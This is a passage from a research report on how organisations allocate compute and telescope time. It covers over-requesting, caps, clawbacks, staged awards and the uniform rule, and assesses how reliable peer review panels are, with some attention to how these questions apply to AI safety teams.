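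Simakov and colleagues found that 4,688 of the 13,226 awards, each for one project's time on one machine, went completely unused. Most of the unused awards were small. The largest 1 percent of awards had a usage rate of 97 percent, compared with 39 percent for the smallest quarter. Startup awards, which let researchers try out a machine, had a rate of 67 percent. If over-requesting caused most of the waste, we would expect to see that waste in the large awards, where competition was fiercest. The small unused awards seem more likely to come from abandoned plans, or from researchers who accepted time on a machine in case they needed it.

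Better evidence would come from applicants who received everything they asked for. If they consistently left a third unused, their requests were too high, though possibly by honest mistake. Stronger evidence still would be applicants with similar projects asking for less after a centre suddenly doubled its capacity. The most likely explanation would be that earlier applicants had asked for more because they feared cuts.

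### Padded running times

Researchers have better evidence on users' run-time estimates, because the scheduler records both the estimate and the actual run time. An earlier analysis of NERSC's workload, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that 60 percent of jobs needed only half the time requested.

One scientist who used NERSC explained in an interview why they requested more time than their simulations usually took. Some simulations usually finished in 20 minutes but had taken as long as 45 when the machine was slow, so the scientist always requested an hour. Larger ones took between one and a half and two and a half hours, and the scientist requested three. NERSC's scheduler kills any job that exceeds its time limit, and the work done so far is lost. Because a job's speed depended partly on what other people were running, requesting only the average time would have risked losing that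 work.

Schedulers can fit short jobs into gaps between large ones, so a user who pads a two-hour time limit to three hours may wait longer for the job to start. NERSC charges a project's award for the hours a job takes, not the hours its user requested, so a padded limit doesn't directly use up the award or give the team more compute. It inflates the team's compute request only if the team bases its proposal on the padded times.

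Zachariadis and colleagues studied padding in the UK. They interviewed people at seven organisations that run or fund research computing, and between April and June 2026 they surveyed ten people with 16 questions. Respondents reported that users systematically overestimate running times and add deliberate buffers. But six of the ten were system administrators, facility managers or research software engineers, and the other four worked for funders or in policy and institutional roles, so the answers mainly reflect what these people believe about users. They see many accounts every day, so they are probably right that jobs finish early, but they are less able to tell whether a user pads a request out of nervousness or to gain an advantage.

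Most centres charge for the processors a job reserves, whether or not it keeps them busy. Drawing on interviews, Zachariadis and colleagues argue that this rewards users who reserve too much, because a reserved but idle processor appears in the accounts as fully used. A centre that looks only at these accounts could conclude that its users need every processor they reserve.

They also built a model of how a user chooses an estimate. The user wants to finish the job, dislikes waiting, and may face a penalty for a poor estimate:

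expected benefit = value of the finished job − cost of waiting − penalty

A longer estimate makes it less likely that the scheduler kills the job, but usually lengthens the wait and may increase the penalty. This is a reasonable description of the choice, but the simulations in the same work do not test it, because no simulated user chooses an estimate.

In the closest experiment, Zachariadis and colleagues simulated 7,000 jobs on a cluster of 38,400 cores, with a workload modelled on a real US machine. When they shortened a fifth of the jobs, the average wait across all jobs fell from 222 to 195 minutes. It fell further, to 173 minutes, when they kept the jobs in their original order instead of letting the scheduler rearrange them. Many jobs that they had not shortened started earlier or later than before.

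The experiment shows that the length of one person's jobs affects how long other people wait. It doesn't show how much padding affects those waits, because the shortened jobs actually took less time. Testing that would require keeping the jobs the same and changing only the time users requested for them. The figures also come from a single simulated period, so the exact number of minutes means little.

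All of this evidence concerns computers, and applicants for time on telescopes or beamlines (stations where scientists use intense X-rays from a particle accelerator) may behave differently. They have the same incentive to ask for too much if the facility trims requests, but much less incentive if it grants each request in full or not at all. An astronomer's request is probably easier to check, since a reviewer can estimate how long a telescope must observe an object of known brightness. The astronomer could still list more objects than the study requires.

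### What over-requesting costs

When applicants ask for more than they need, the most visible harm is that compute sits idle in one team's account while another team goes without. How bad this is depends on what an award consists of. On most supercomputers, it is a budget of hours that a team uses by joining a queue, so when one team leaves hours unused, the machine runs other people's jobs. If a company instead assigns 500 chips to a team for a quarter, those chips may stand idle whenever the team has nothing to run. Unused hours can still do harm, because a centre that expects teams to use their full budgets will turn away projects it had room for.

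Inflated requests also mislead whoever decides how much compute to provide. Lee and colleagues warn that orders placed during a shortage can have "little or even negative" value as information. In the three-team example, an executive who saw requests for 222 units might conclude that safety research needed more than double its allocation, when another 20 units would cover every need. Or the executive might suspect padding and ignore the requests, and the teams would never get the 20 units.

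Over-requesting can even help applicants as a group. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere let a supplier decide how much capacity to build for its retailers. They found that the supplier can build more under a rule that encourages inflated orders than under one that encourages truthful orders. Switching to the truthful rule can then lower profits for everyone, including the retailers. A safety team might similarly reason that if executives always give too little to safety, inflated requests push them in the right direction. This works only while the executives respond to the requests, and a manager who has seen a team leave half its award unused will probably trust the next request less.

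Candid applicants lose the most. If the interpretability team keeps asking for its true 20 units while the other teams adjust their requests in response to each other, it receives 10.8. It would have received 16.7 if everyone had been honest, and 20 if it had adjusted its request too. The 9.2 units it loses by not doing so, nearly half of what it needs, all go to the training team. Newcomers are likely to lose compute this way without knowing it, because they haven't yet learned how much everyone else adds to their requests.

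A shortfall can also hurt some projects more than others. The training team gets 45 of the 65 units it needs. It can drop one or two models if it is training several. But if it needs all 65 units for a single run, the 45 may be of little use, and the company would have done better to refuse the project and meet the other two teams' needs in full.

### Whether safety teams have the same incentive

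None of these studies looked at AI safety teams. Whether those teams have an incentive to pad their requests depends first on how the resource holder divides its compute. A team that uses the CAIS cluster has no fixed award to inflate, because it can use as many GPU-hours as it can get through the queue. INCITE rejects many proposals but appears to trim the successful ones only slightly, so applicants there gain little by padding and may put off reviewers. The Alignment Project's first application form gave applicants 200 words for the whole budget, which leaves reviewers little to check and so makes padding easier, but padding would help applicants only if the funders usually cut the amounts requested.

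The incentive is probably stronger inside companies. By Kahn's account, OpenAI's Superalignment team could rarely get extra compute between quarterly budgets. Such a team has good reason to ask for a large budget at the start, since it can't count on getting more later. Google's pause of some research projects in 2024 could have had a similar effect. Researchers who have lost compute their company promised them may want to build up a surplus, much as the 73 stores did when supplies ran low.

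Over-requesting is also hard to detect in safety research. A team that studies unexpected behaviour in a new model can't list all its experiments in advance, so it needs a large reserve, which looks the same as padding. Such a team can usually use surplus compute too, by repeating a test with more prompts or trying a larger model. This brings it closer to the case in the last row of the table, where everyone asks for the maximum.

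However, safety teams at one company work on related problems and may care about each other's results. A researcher who knows that 10,000 extra GPU-hours would be taken from a colleague's experiment may hesitate to ask for them. The teams also deal with the same managers every quarter, so a reputation for padding could hurt them. These restraints are plausible, but they would be weaker between outside groups that compete for the same grant and never meet.

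The closest to direct evidence from an AI company is the account of Google Brain's internal market, where some researchers spent absent teammates' credits. They were looking for ways around the limits on their compute, but those credits would otherwise have gone unspent, and nobody reported that the researchers had exaggerated their needs to get them. The account also isn't specific to safety researchers.

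A company could use its own records to check whether teams ask for more compute because they expect cuts or because they need it. It would need each team's requests, awards, use and planned experiments for several quarters. If requests rose sharply after a quarter of deep cuts while planned experiments stayed about the same size, the teams were probably allowing for the next cut. If requests grew in step with planned experiments, the company would have a real shortage of compute for safety research.

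## Rules that discourage over-requesting

A resource holder can cap requests, take back unused compute, or release compute in stages, for example by making a small test award first. Supercomputer centres already use all three methods. The uniform rule, which comes from economic theory, divides the supply so that no team gains by exaggerating its need. Each of these rules can also hurt applicants who asked for exactly what they needed.

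### Request caps

A request cap limits how much compute an applicant may request in one proposal. The US Department of Energy sets caps in the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), a competition for up to 30 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. In October 2022, the department invited proposals for 2023–24 and said it would not review any request for more than 25 percent of the time available, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Announces 2022 Leadership Computing Challenge* (2022). The DOE Office of Science's *Pre-proposal Submission Information* repeated the rule a year later. On Frontier, the cap was 5.5 million of ALCC's 22 million node-hours, according to the older version of the office's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*.

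For 2025–26, the department replaced the percentage with a maximum for each machine, according to DOE Office of Science's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)*. The newer version of its *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* allows requests for up to 2 million of 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 2 million of 16 million on Aurora. The limit on NERSC's Perlmutter barely changed and is still about 24 percent. The 2026–27 competition also has a maximum, and the office's *Call for Proposals* directs applicants with very large projects to INCITE.

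The department's stated reason for lowering the limit is to distribute projects and hours fairly, not to discourage inflated requests. Under the old limit, four projects could have taken all of ALCC's time on Frontier. Under the new one, it would take ten. A cap limits how much time one inflated request can take, but a team that needs 500,000 node-hours can still ask for 2 million.

Applicants can get round a cap by splitting one project into several proposals. LCRC, Argonne's computing centre for its own staff, tries to prevent this by capping the combined requests from each lead researcher. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Allocations & Renewals* sets the cap at 35,000 node-hours a quarter on each of the centre's two larger clusters. A colleague could still submit part of the project as lead researcher. There can also be good reasons to split a project. UKRI's *DiRAC Resource Allocation Committee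 Facility Time Opportunity (RAC19)* (2026) advises applicants whose projects cover very different themes to submit separate proposals, because reviewers find it hard to assess very large ones.

Caps do the most harm to honest requests for projects that are worthless below a certain size. Two million node-hours on Frontier are 8 million GPU-hours, less than a third of what the retraining experiment needs, even if Frontier's chips were as fast as H100s. A team that stopped a third of the way through would have no finished model to test. It could split the experiment into four proposals, but all four would have to be approved. If each had an even chance and the decisions were independent, the team would have a one-in-sixteen chance of getting the full amount.

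A softer cap avoids this problem. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* tells applicants who want more than 2 million node-hours to be very explicit about why, and to talk to the programme's manager or a centre's director of science. NERSC's 2025 application form displayed a warning when a request exceeded 10 percent of the relevant programme's pool. Both approaches still allow large experiments, though a persuasive applicant can also get a padded request approved.

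### Clawbacks

A clawback takes back awarded compute that a project has not used by a set date. NERSC does this every quarter for most of its projects and returns the time to the Department of Energy programme it came from, whose managers can reassign it. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* justifies the policy with figures for GPU awards in 2024. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of projects in neither group.

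| Date in 2024 | On pace to use at least 90 percent of the award | Had already used 90 percent | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 27.0% | 7.3% | 65.7% |
| 1 July | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% |
| 1 October | 39.7% | 23.9% | 36.4% |

By October, nearly a quarter of projects had little or no compute time left, while more than a third were behind on using theirs, so moving time from the second group to the first makes sense. But the share that was behind had fallen by 29 percentage points since April. Many projects that looked idle in spring were evidently starting late, although the threat of losing time may have led some of them to speed up.

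The rules change every year. In 2024, NERSC compared each project's total use to date with the quarterly plan in its proposal and took back half of any shortfall, as an earlier version of NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* explains. A project that had 1,000 node-hours and planned to use 250 each quarter, but used only 50, would have lost 100 after the first quarter, 200 after the second and 300 after the third. By October it would have used 150 and lost 600, leaving 250 for the rest of the year.

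Suppose a programme claws back unused time from two teams that each requested 1,000 node-hours for the year, leaving each with 250 in October. One team needed only 200 for the whole year and padded its request in case of cuts. The other needs all 1,000 but has had to wait for a new model. The first team now needs only 50 more hours, while the second is 600 short. The second can ask the programme's managers for more, but they may have already given the time away. This kind of clawback recovers unused compute but gives teams little reason to ask for less, because a team that over-requests loses only hours it didn't need.

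A team can also use less than its full award because it has become more efficient. Alex (2025), a physicist on the GlueX particle experiment, told colleagues that they had used only 86,000 of the 200,000 node-hours NERSC had awarded them. They had improved their software settings early in the year, then processed two full years of data and part of a third in far fewer hours than planned. NERSC gave them 50,000 for the next year, much less than they had asked for, and Alex assumed that their low use was part of the reason. The smaller award did only modest harm because it was nearly enough for their next task. But if savings regularly lead to smaller awards, teams have less reason to improve their code.

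A clawback can take all of a project's remaining compute. On 15 October 2025, NERSC removed 94,463 node-hours from a physics project in one step, which was everything the project had left, according to the notice sent to the team (Orginos 2025, *Allocation transfer notification for hadron*).

Such losses give teams a reason to run jobs they don't need. The incentive is strongest where a small difference in use leads to a large difference in the cut, as it does under ALCC's own clawback. According to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used between 25 and 50 percent of its award by 1 March 2027 will lose a quarter of the rest. With an award of 1 million node-hours, a team that has used 499,000 would lose about 125,000. It could avoid the loss by using another 2,000 on pointless runs, which would take it past 50 percent.

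NERSC's 2024 formula had no such threshold. Each wasted hour saved a project half an hour at the next reduction, so wasting hours helped only if the project stayed behind for several quarters. A team could protect its allocation with less waste by planning most of its use for the last quarter, which made it look on schedule until then. NERSC says it will talk to users and programme managers if the plans for the whole centre put too much use in one quarter, but a few such plans wouldn't show up in the total.

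Other US laboratories limit their clawbacks. Under EMSL's *Lack of Use*, a project never has less left than if it had used its award at a steady rate. A project that starts late can still work at the planned pace, but it can't make up for the delay. In an example in NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions*, a project that had time taken away in one quarter loses more in the next only if the new reduction would be larger. It doesn't get the earlier time back if it catches up.

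### DiRAC's expiring credits

DiRAC splits each award into quarters, and unused time expires at the end of each quarter. It also lowers the scores of later proposals from teams that used too little without a valid reason. This is a stronger deterrent than NERSC's clawback because a team that over-requests can lose more than its surplus. UKRI gives technical problems, illness and caring responsibilities as examples of valid reasons, but doesn't say whether a team like GlueX, which finished its work in fewer hours, would have a valid reason.

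DiRAC reviews a project when it uses less than 80 percent of its quarterly allocation, or less than 50 percent for small projects. In *Optimising RAC and system usage*, a talk about DiRAC's Durham site, Basden explained that he emails these teams and refers them to the allocation committee after two low quarters in a row without a valid reason. Teams can avoid this by returning time they won't use. On one machine, DiRAC tried contacting projects halfway through the quarter if they seemed likely to use less than half their time, and offered not to count any returned time against them. Most ignored the offer and then used too little, but the few who accepted freed some time for others.

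Basden also described a plan to carry half of a team's unused time into the next quarter automatically. He wanted to prevent a rush at the end of each quarter and "needless jobs". He gave no count of such jobs, but he watches use closely and apparently considers them a problem. The 2026 rules still don't allow carry-over.

Suppose a team has 100 units for the quarter and needs only 60. It can admit this and perhaps get less next time, or run another 20 units of work to reach the 80-unit threshold. A safety team could easily do this by repeating a test. It may not even need to run anything, since most centres count reserved processors as used even when they sit idle. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend comparing what each project requested with what it used, but this would catch idle processors only if centres also recorded the work those processors did.

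### Staged awards

In a staged award, a team first gets a small amount of compute, and its measured results determine whether it gets more. DiRAC's seedcorn awards could serve as a first stage. They offer up to 1,000 GPU-hours, and researchers can apply at any time. DiRAC's longest projects can run for three years, but DiRAC fixes only the first year's amount and may change the rest. ALCC now also accepts plans for up to three years, and teams must submit a renewal proposal before each new year.

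The altered-text experiment by Tice and colleagues could grow in stages in this way. One of their runs took 20,000 GPU-hours. A model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the text, would need about a hundredth of that, or 200 GPU-hours. At each stage before the last, the team would train two models, one with the altered text and one without. The last stage would need only one run, because the company's finished model would serve as the comparison.

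| Stage | GPU-hours | Results needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two models with 0.69 billion parameters | 400 | The code and tests work, and the team knows how long a run takes |
| Two models with 6.9 billion parameters | 40,000 | The altered text clearly reduces bad choices |
| Two models with 69 billion parameters | 4 million | The benefit has not faded as the models have grown |
| Last tenth of training for a frontier model | 25 million | |

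If the benefit disappears in the second stage, the company has used about 40,000 GPU-hours to find out, rather than 29 million. The early stages also make padding harder. If the first stage takes 500 GPU-hours instead of 400, the company's engineers can expect the second to take about 50,000, and a request for 80,000 needs an explanation. This helps honest teams too, because they no longer need to guess how much compute a large run will take.

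A team could run its small models inefficiently to make the next stage appear to need more compute, although engineers who inspect the code might notice. Exaggerated results are probably a bigger danger. When the next 4 million GPU-hours depend on a clear benefit, the team has a strong motive to choose test questions that make the benefit look largest. The team and the company should therefore agree before the first run on the questions and on how large the benefit has to be. The company should also sometimes grant compute for a larger run after a disappointing result, since learning that a safety method has stopped working may be just as important as learning that it works.

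Some experiments can't start with a small model. A model with 0.69 billion parameters may be unable to recognise that someone is testing it, so an experiment on how models behave when they recognise a test would fail at the first stage even if the idea behind it were sound. A team planning such an experiment should start with a few trials on a large model.

Staging also takes time. The three decisions in the table would add more than seven months if each took as long as XSEDE's quarterly cycle. The company also has to keep compute available for stages that may never happen, though it could run interruptible jobs on those chips until the team is ready.

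### The uniform rule

The uniform rule gives every team its full request up to a common ceiling, set so that the awards add up to the supply. If the interpretability, testing and training teams need 20, 35 and 65 units and the company has 100, an equal share would be 33.3 units. The interpretability team needs less than that, so it gets its 20, leaving 80 for the other two. Half of that is 40, which is more than the testing team needs, so it gets its 35. The training team gets the remaining 45, which is therefore the ceiling.

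No team can do better by lying. The interpretability and testing teams already have exactly what they want. If the training team asked for 50 or 100, the others would still take 55 between them and it would still get 45. If it asked for 40, it would get 40. The same is true for any set of requests, because a team below the ceiling gets what it asked for and a team at the ceiling can't raise the ceiling by asking for more. Unlike under proportional cuts, a team doesn't have to guess how much the others have padded their requests.

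*The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) proved that only the uniform rule ensures that no team can gain by misstating what it wants (strategy-proofness), no team gets more than it wants when there is too little to go round (efficiency), and awards depend on what teams want and not on who they are (anonymity). Equal shares would give the interpretability team 13.3 units it has no use for. Proportional cuts encourage teams to inflate their requests, and first come, first served favours whoever asks first.

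Sprumont assumed that each team has one ideal amount and likes an award less the further it is above or below that amount. He showed that under an efficient, strategy-proof rule, a team can change its award by lying only if it lies about its ideal amount. The team must get its ideal amount unless that amount is above an upper limit or below a lower one, and both limits depend only on what the other teams report. Otherwise a team could sometimes move its award closer to the ideal by lying. Anonymity requires the same formula for every team's limits, and the only such formula that makes the awards add up to the supply gives the uniform rule.

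The rule protects against lying, but it ignores merit. The training team gets 45 units whether its experiment is brilliant or pointless. A review panel could reject weak proposals first and apply the rule to the rest, but the rule would still treat a barely acceptable project like an outstanding one. It also treats compute that a team needs the same as compute it would merely like to have. If GPU-hours are free and all three teams could use 100 units for something, each can honestly ask for 100 and will get 33.3.

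Sprumont also assumed that the list of teams is fixed. Suppose the training team splits into two teams that ask for 32.5 units each. The four requests are now 20, 32.5, 32.5 and 35, and the ceiling falls to 26.7. The two halves of the training team get 53.3 units between them, 8.3 more than before, all of it from the testing team. The testing team can respond by splitting too, and the teams then compete by splitting instead of by inflating their requests. A company could prevent much of this by treating everyone who reports to the same manager as one applicant. An outside funder would find it harder to tell whether two groups are really one.

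### Steady, sudden and all-or-nothing projects

A team that runs much the same safety tests on every new model version has fairly steady needs. Its past use is a good guide to its next request, so the company can check for padding and take back unused hours with little harm. The uniform rule also suits such a team, because it can run somewhat fewer tests if it hits the ceiling.

Other teams have to wait for an event, such as the release of a model that behaves strangely. Say a team has 100 units for the year, planned at 25 a quarter. It uses 5 in each of the first two quarters and then needs 90. Under DiRAC's rules, it would have only 25 for the third quarter. NERSC's 2024 formula would have left it 60, and EMSL's would leave at least 50. A company could instead give the team a small regular award and keep a shared reserve for emergencies, so that the team wouldn't have to request 100 units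 in January just in case. The team could then draw on the reserve in stages, provided someone can approve each stage within a day or two.

Projects that can't use less than a fixed amount of compute, like the retraining experiment, should get either their full request or a refusal. Proportional cuts and the uniform rule can both leave them with too little to use, and a hard cap can exclude them. Smaller experiments beforehand can show whether such a project should get its full request. DiRAC has rules for a similar case, projects that need most or all of a machine for more than two days. The team must justify the request and provide a detailed timeline. DiRAC then agrees on a fixed start date and moves other users to other machines. If the team isn't ready on that date, it doesn't get the lost time back. A company could grant compute for the retraining experiment on the same terms, with a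 date by which the team must have the checkpoint, the altered text and working code.

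## How far reviewers' judgments can be relied on

Reviewers' judgments can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own test. Noise is chance disagreement between reviewers, and a resource holder can measure it by sending the same proposals to two panels. Bias means that something irrelevant to merit, such as the applicant's gender, affects the score. The resource holder can test for it by hiding or changing only that detail. Reviewers have a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from the decision. Comparing their scores with those of disinterested reviewers for the same proposals should show its effect. Conservatism means marking down risky work even when its expected benefit is as high as that of safer work. It is the hardest to test for because someone has to estimate the expected benefit first.

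### Two committees for the same papers

The best-known measurements of noise in reviewers' judgments come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014, its programme chairs picked 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers at random and had two separate committees judge each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, or 26 percent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

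Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers from the 2021 conference, without telling the reviewers. This time the committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on only 35 percent. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

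Many of these papers were borderline. When the people who had chaired the disputed reviews were surveyed, they said in 48 percent of responses that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous panel can't assume that another panel would agree.

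The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would choose more arbitrarily. If the same is true of compute, a company that funds one safety project in ten should trust its panel's choices less than a company that funds one in three. Some authors in the experiment put more effort into answering the reviewers who liked their paper more, which may have increased the disagreement.

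Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, perceived quality and individual opinion each accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A conference can correct for leniency, but it can't determine which of two conflicting opinions is right.

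Seven years later, they looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among the 414 accepted papers. Reviewers were apparently better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, citations are a crude measure of value, and any correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores were all fairly high.

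### The cut-off at a telescope

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) runs several large telescopes in Chile and receives about 900 proposals every six months. In the years for which it has published detailed figures, six astronomers on each panel graded proposals at home, dropped the lowest-ranked ones, and then met to discuss the rest and vote in secret. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, analysed more than 140,000 grades that reviewers had given to nearly 15,000 proposals before these meetings.

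Patat compared reviewers who had graded the same proposals. When one reviewer put a proposal in the top quarter, another did the same about a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time by chance. Two groups of three reviewers agreed on 43 percent of the top quarter. ESO did not have two full panels grade the same proposals, so Patat used a model to estimate that two panels would agree on about 55 percent of the top quarter. His estimate for the two middle quarters was only 33 percent.

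In the model, a grade is a proposal's true merit plus a random error. The model fits the data best when a single reviewer's errors are 1.7 times as large as the differences in true merit between proposals. Suppose a safety panel's reviewers are as noisy as ESO's, and the panel can fund a third of its proposals, all for the same amount of compute. If merit and errors both follow bell curves, a project's chances of getting funded are roughly as follows.

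| True merit of the project | 3 reviewers | 6 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 95% of proposals | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Better than 75% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| Better than 67%, right at the cut-off | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Better than 50% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
| Better than 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |

The panel judges outstanding and poor projects quite reliably, but its decision on a project at the cut-off is close to random, even with twelve reviewers. Most contested awards are near the cut-off. *How to access astronomical observation facilities?* (2026), a guide for applicants, suggests that only a few percent of telescope proposals are clearly weak and about as many are clearly excellent.

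Reviewers' mistakes near the cut-off matter less to the resource holder than to the applicants, because projects there have similar merit and funding the wrong one wastes little. This is also an argument for the partial lotteries that UKRI uses. The retraining experiment, however, is so large that wrongly approving it could displace dozens of smaller projects. A company should spend most of its reviewing effort on requests of that size.

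### Hubble's anonymous proposals

Between 2001 and 2013, men who applied for time on the Hubble Space Telescope had a higher success rate than women in each of eleven rounds. Reid (2014) points out in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* that the gap in any one round could have been chance, but the pattern suggests a systematic effect. If men and women were equally likely to have the higher rate in each round, men would lead in all eleven about once in 2,000 tries. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of applications to the X-ray telescope XMM-Newton, reports that 23.5 percent of men's Hubble proposals succeeded over the whole period, compared with 18.1 percent of women's.

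These figures alone don't prove that reviewers were biased against women. Men's and women's success rates were closer among applicants who had earned their doctorates since 2000, so part of the gap may have come from differences in seniority.

In 2018, the review of Hubble proposals became dual-anonymous, meaning that reviewers and applicants learn each other's names only after the decisions. Women then had a success rate of 8.7 percent and men 8.0 percent. It was the first time in 18 years that women had done better, and NASA decided to use the method for all its facilities, according to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019). But men were ahead again in the next three rounds, which were also anonymous.

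The 2018 result is weak evidence that anonymity helped women. If men and women had each submitted 500 proposals, the difference would have been three or four awards. The Hubble program also made all proposals anonymous at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and competition was much tougher that year. A better test would give the same proposals to two panels and show the applicants' names to only one.

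The XMM-Newton study also reports that the success rate of early-career scientists rose from about 5 to about 30 percent under anonymous review. This is hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of about 8 percent in the first anonymous round, and the figure may instead be their share of the awards.

There is more evidence about reputation from the ALMA radio telescope in Chile. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, found that applicants who had applied in every round ranked above average while reviewers could see who led each team, but lost much of that advantage under anonymous review. The decline began in 2019, when ALMA still showed reviewers the team members' names but shuffled them to hide who the leader was. Reviewers may have been giving famous applicants undeserved credit, or they may have been right to expect more from experienced teams. The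 rankings alone can't show which, and nobody has compared what the teams did with their telescope time.

The same study found no significant gender gap at ALMA before or after the change. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a companion study on the INTEGRAL satellite, reports that earlier studies had found men doing better than women at ALMA and three other radio facilities.

### Can safety proposals be anonymous?

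Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI safety. A reviewer of a proposal to extend the altered-text experiment will probably guess that it comes from Tice and colleagues. Inside a company, everyone may know which team works on which question. Removing names might still help a little, because some reviewers would guess wrong.

A team's record can also matter, since a company would be foolish to approve the retraining experiment without checking that the team can manage a large training run. Reviewers could first score the question and the method without seeing the team's names. Staff could then check whether the team can do the work and reject the proposal if it can't, but they could not raise its score. This adds a step, and a new team without a record would need some other way to prove itself, such as a small test award.

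### When applicants review each other

The astronomer Michael Merrifield once had three weeks to grade 113 European Southern Observatory proposals. In *Telescope time without tears* (2009), he and Donald Saari, an expert on the mathematics of voting, then proposed a system now called distributed review. Each applicant ranks a few of the other applicants' proposals in the order they think the community would choose. The last proposal on a list gets 0 points, the next one up gets 1, and so on. The organisers add up the points to rank all the proposals, and reject the proposal of anyone who fails to deliver their reviews.

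An applicant can gain by marking down a rival. Suppose a team has to rank proposals B, C, D and E, and everyone else would rank them in that order. The team's own proposal is about as good as B, and both are near the cut-off. Each proposal has four reviewers, who can each give it up to 3 points, so B can earn at most 12. An honest team would give B 3 points. If the team ranks B last, it gives B none, which may be enough to push B below its own proposal.

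Merrifield and Saari's remedy is to compare each applicant's ranking with the combined one. For an applicant who ranks *m* proposals, where *m* is an even number, they calculate

Q = 1 − (sum of the differences in rank) / (*m*² / 2)

Q is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if one is the reverse of the other. As an example, they suggest moving an applicant up the final list if their Q is above 0.6 and down if it is below 0.3. The next table applies these thresholds to the team above, assuming the combined order remains B, C, D, E.

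| The team's ranking | Points for B | Q | Effect on the team's own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E: honest | 3 | 1 | Moves up |
| C, D, E, B: puts its rival last | 0 | 0.25 | Moves down |
| C, B, D, E: puts its rival one place lower | 2 | 0.75 | Moves up |
| E, B, C, D: honestly thinks E is the best | 2 | 0.25 | Moves down |

So the rule punishes crude sabotage but still rewards a team that marks its rival down by a single point. It also treats a reviewer who admires an unpopular proposal the same as a saboteur. Merrifield and Saari simulated a round in which 5 percent of reviewers cheated, and could identify them fairly easily. But the simulated cheats reversed their whole ranking, which is the easiest kind of cheating to detect.

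They recognised that their rule could push reviewers toward "conservative mediocrity", since a reviewer who supports a long shot risks disagreeing with everyone else. They suggested telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative proposals, so that reviewers would expect each other to do so. UKRI's grouping of reviewers deals with the incentive more directly, without requiring anyone to agree with the majority, although two applicants in different groups could still do each other favours.

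### Distributed review in practice

ESO tried distributed review in 2018 with 172 volunteers, each assigned eight proposals. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) found that these reviewers agreed with each other about as often as ESO's regular reviewers did before their meetings. The trial couldn't show whether applicants would sabotage their rivals, because its results had no effect on who got telescope time.

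ESO's normal panels judged the same proposals. Before their meetings, the panels put 37 percent of the volunteers' top quarter in their own top quarter. A simulation had predicted roughly 50 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. After the meetings, the overlap was only 26 percent, almost exactly what chance would produce, though the two methods still agreed on 44 percent of the bottom quarter. The discussions changed the panels' rankings a lot, but nobody knows whether they improved them. Panelists may have corrected each other's mistakes or given in to the most forceful member.

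ALMA has used distributed review for most of its proposals since 2021, with about 1,000 reviewers ranking ten proposals each. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022) report in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* that reviewers delivered 99.7 percent of their first rankings on time, and that ALMA rejected only one proposal because of missing reviews. ALMA did not adopt the reward for agreeing with the majority. Donovan Meyer and colleagues note that such a reward could punish honest differences of opinion.

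Carpenter and Corvillón compared five years of distributed review with eight years of panels. Under distributed review, about 26 percent of proposals got the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. Reviewers on the old panels disagreed almost as much before they met. Two panel members put a pair of proposals in the same order 56 to 57 percent of the time before discussion and 63 to 71 percent afterwards. This increase doesn't show that a second panel would have reached the same decisions, because the members had influenced each other.

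In 2025, ALMA had reviewers rate each other's written comments without knowing who wrote them. They rated 10 percent of the comments as low quality, and students did about as well as senior researchers. A safety programme with several hundred small requests could probably use a similar form of distributed review. ALMA still uses panels for its largest programmes, and a company should do the same for experiments like the retraining one.

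### Whom a safety panel can trust

AI safety has fewer researchers than astronomy, so conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. In its trial, ESO asked reviewers whether they were close to the team or in direct competition with it. Like XSEDE, it excluded anyone from the applicants' institutions. A company can't do this if it uses only its own staff as reviewers. Outside experts may have received money from the same few funders as the applicants, including AI companies. A reviewer who hopes for another grant from a company may hesitate to support a study that could embarrass it. Researchers from rival companies would be more independent in this respect, but they would learn the company's secrets.

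*CABAL* (2026), a study of collusion in peer review, describes earlier research on reviewers who trade favours or try to get assigned a rival's paper so they can give it a bad review. One defence is to assign reviewers partly at random, so that nobody can count on getting a particular proposal. Another is to prevent any two applicants from reviewing each other's proposals. Both defences mean that some proposals go to reviewers who know less about the subject.

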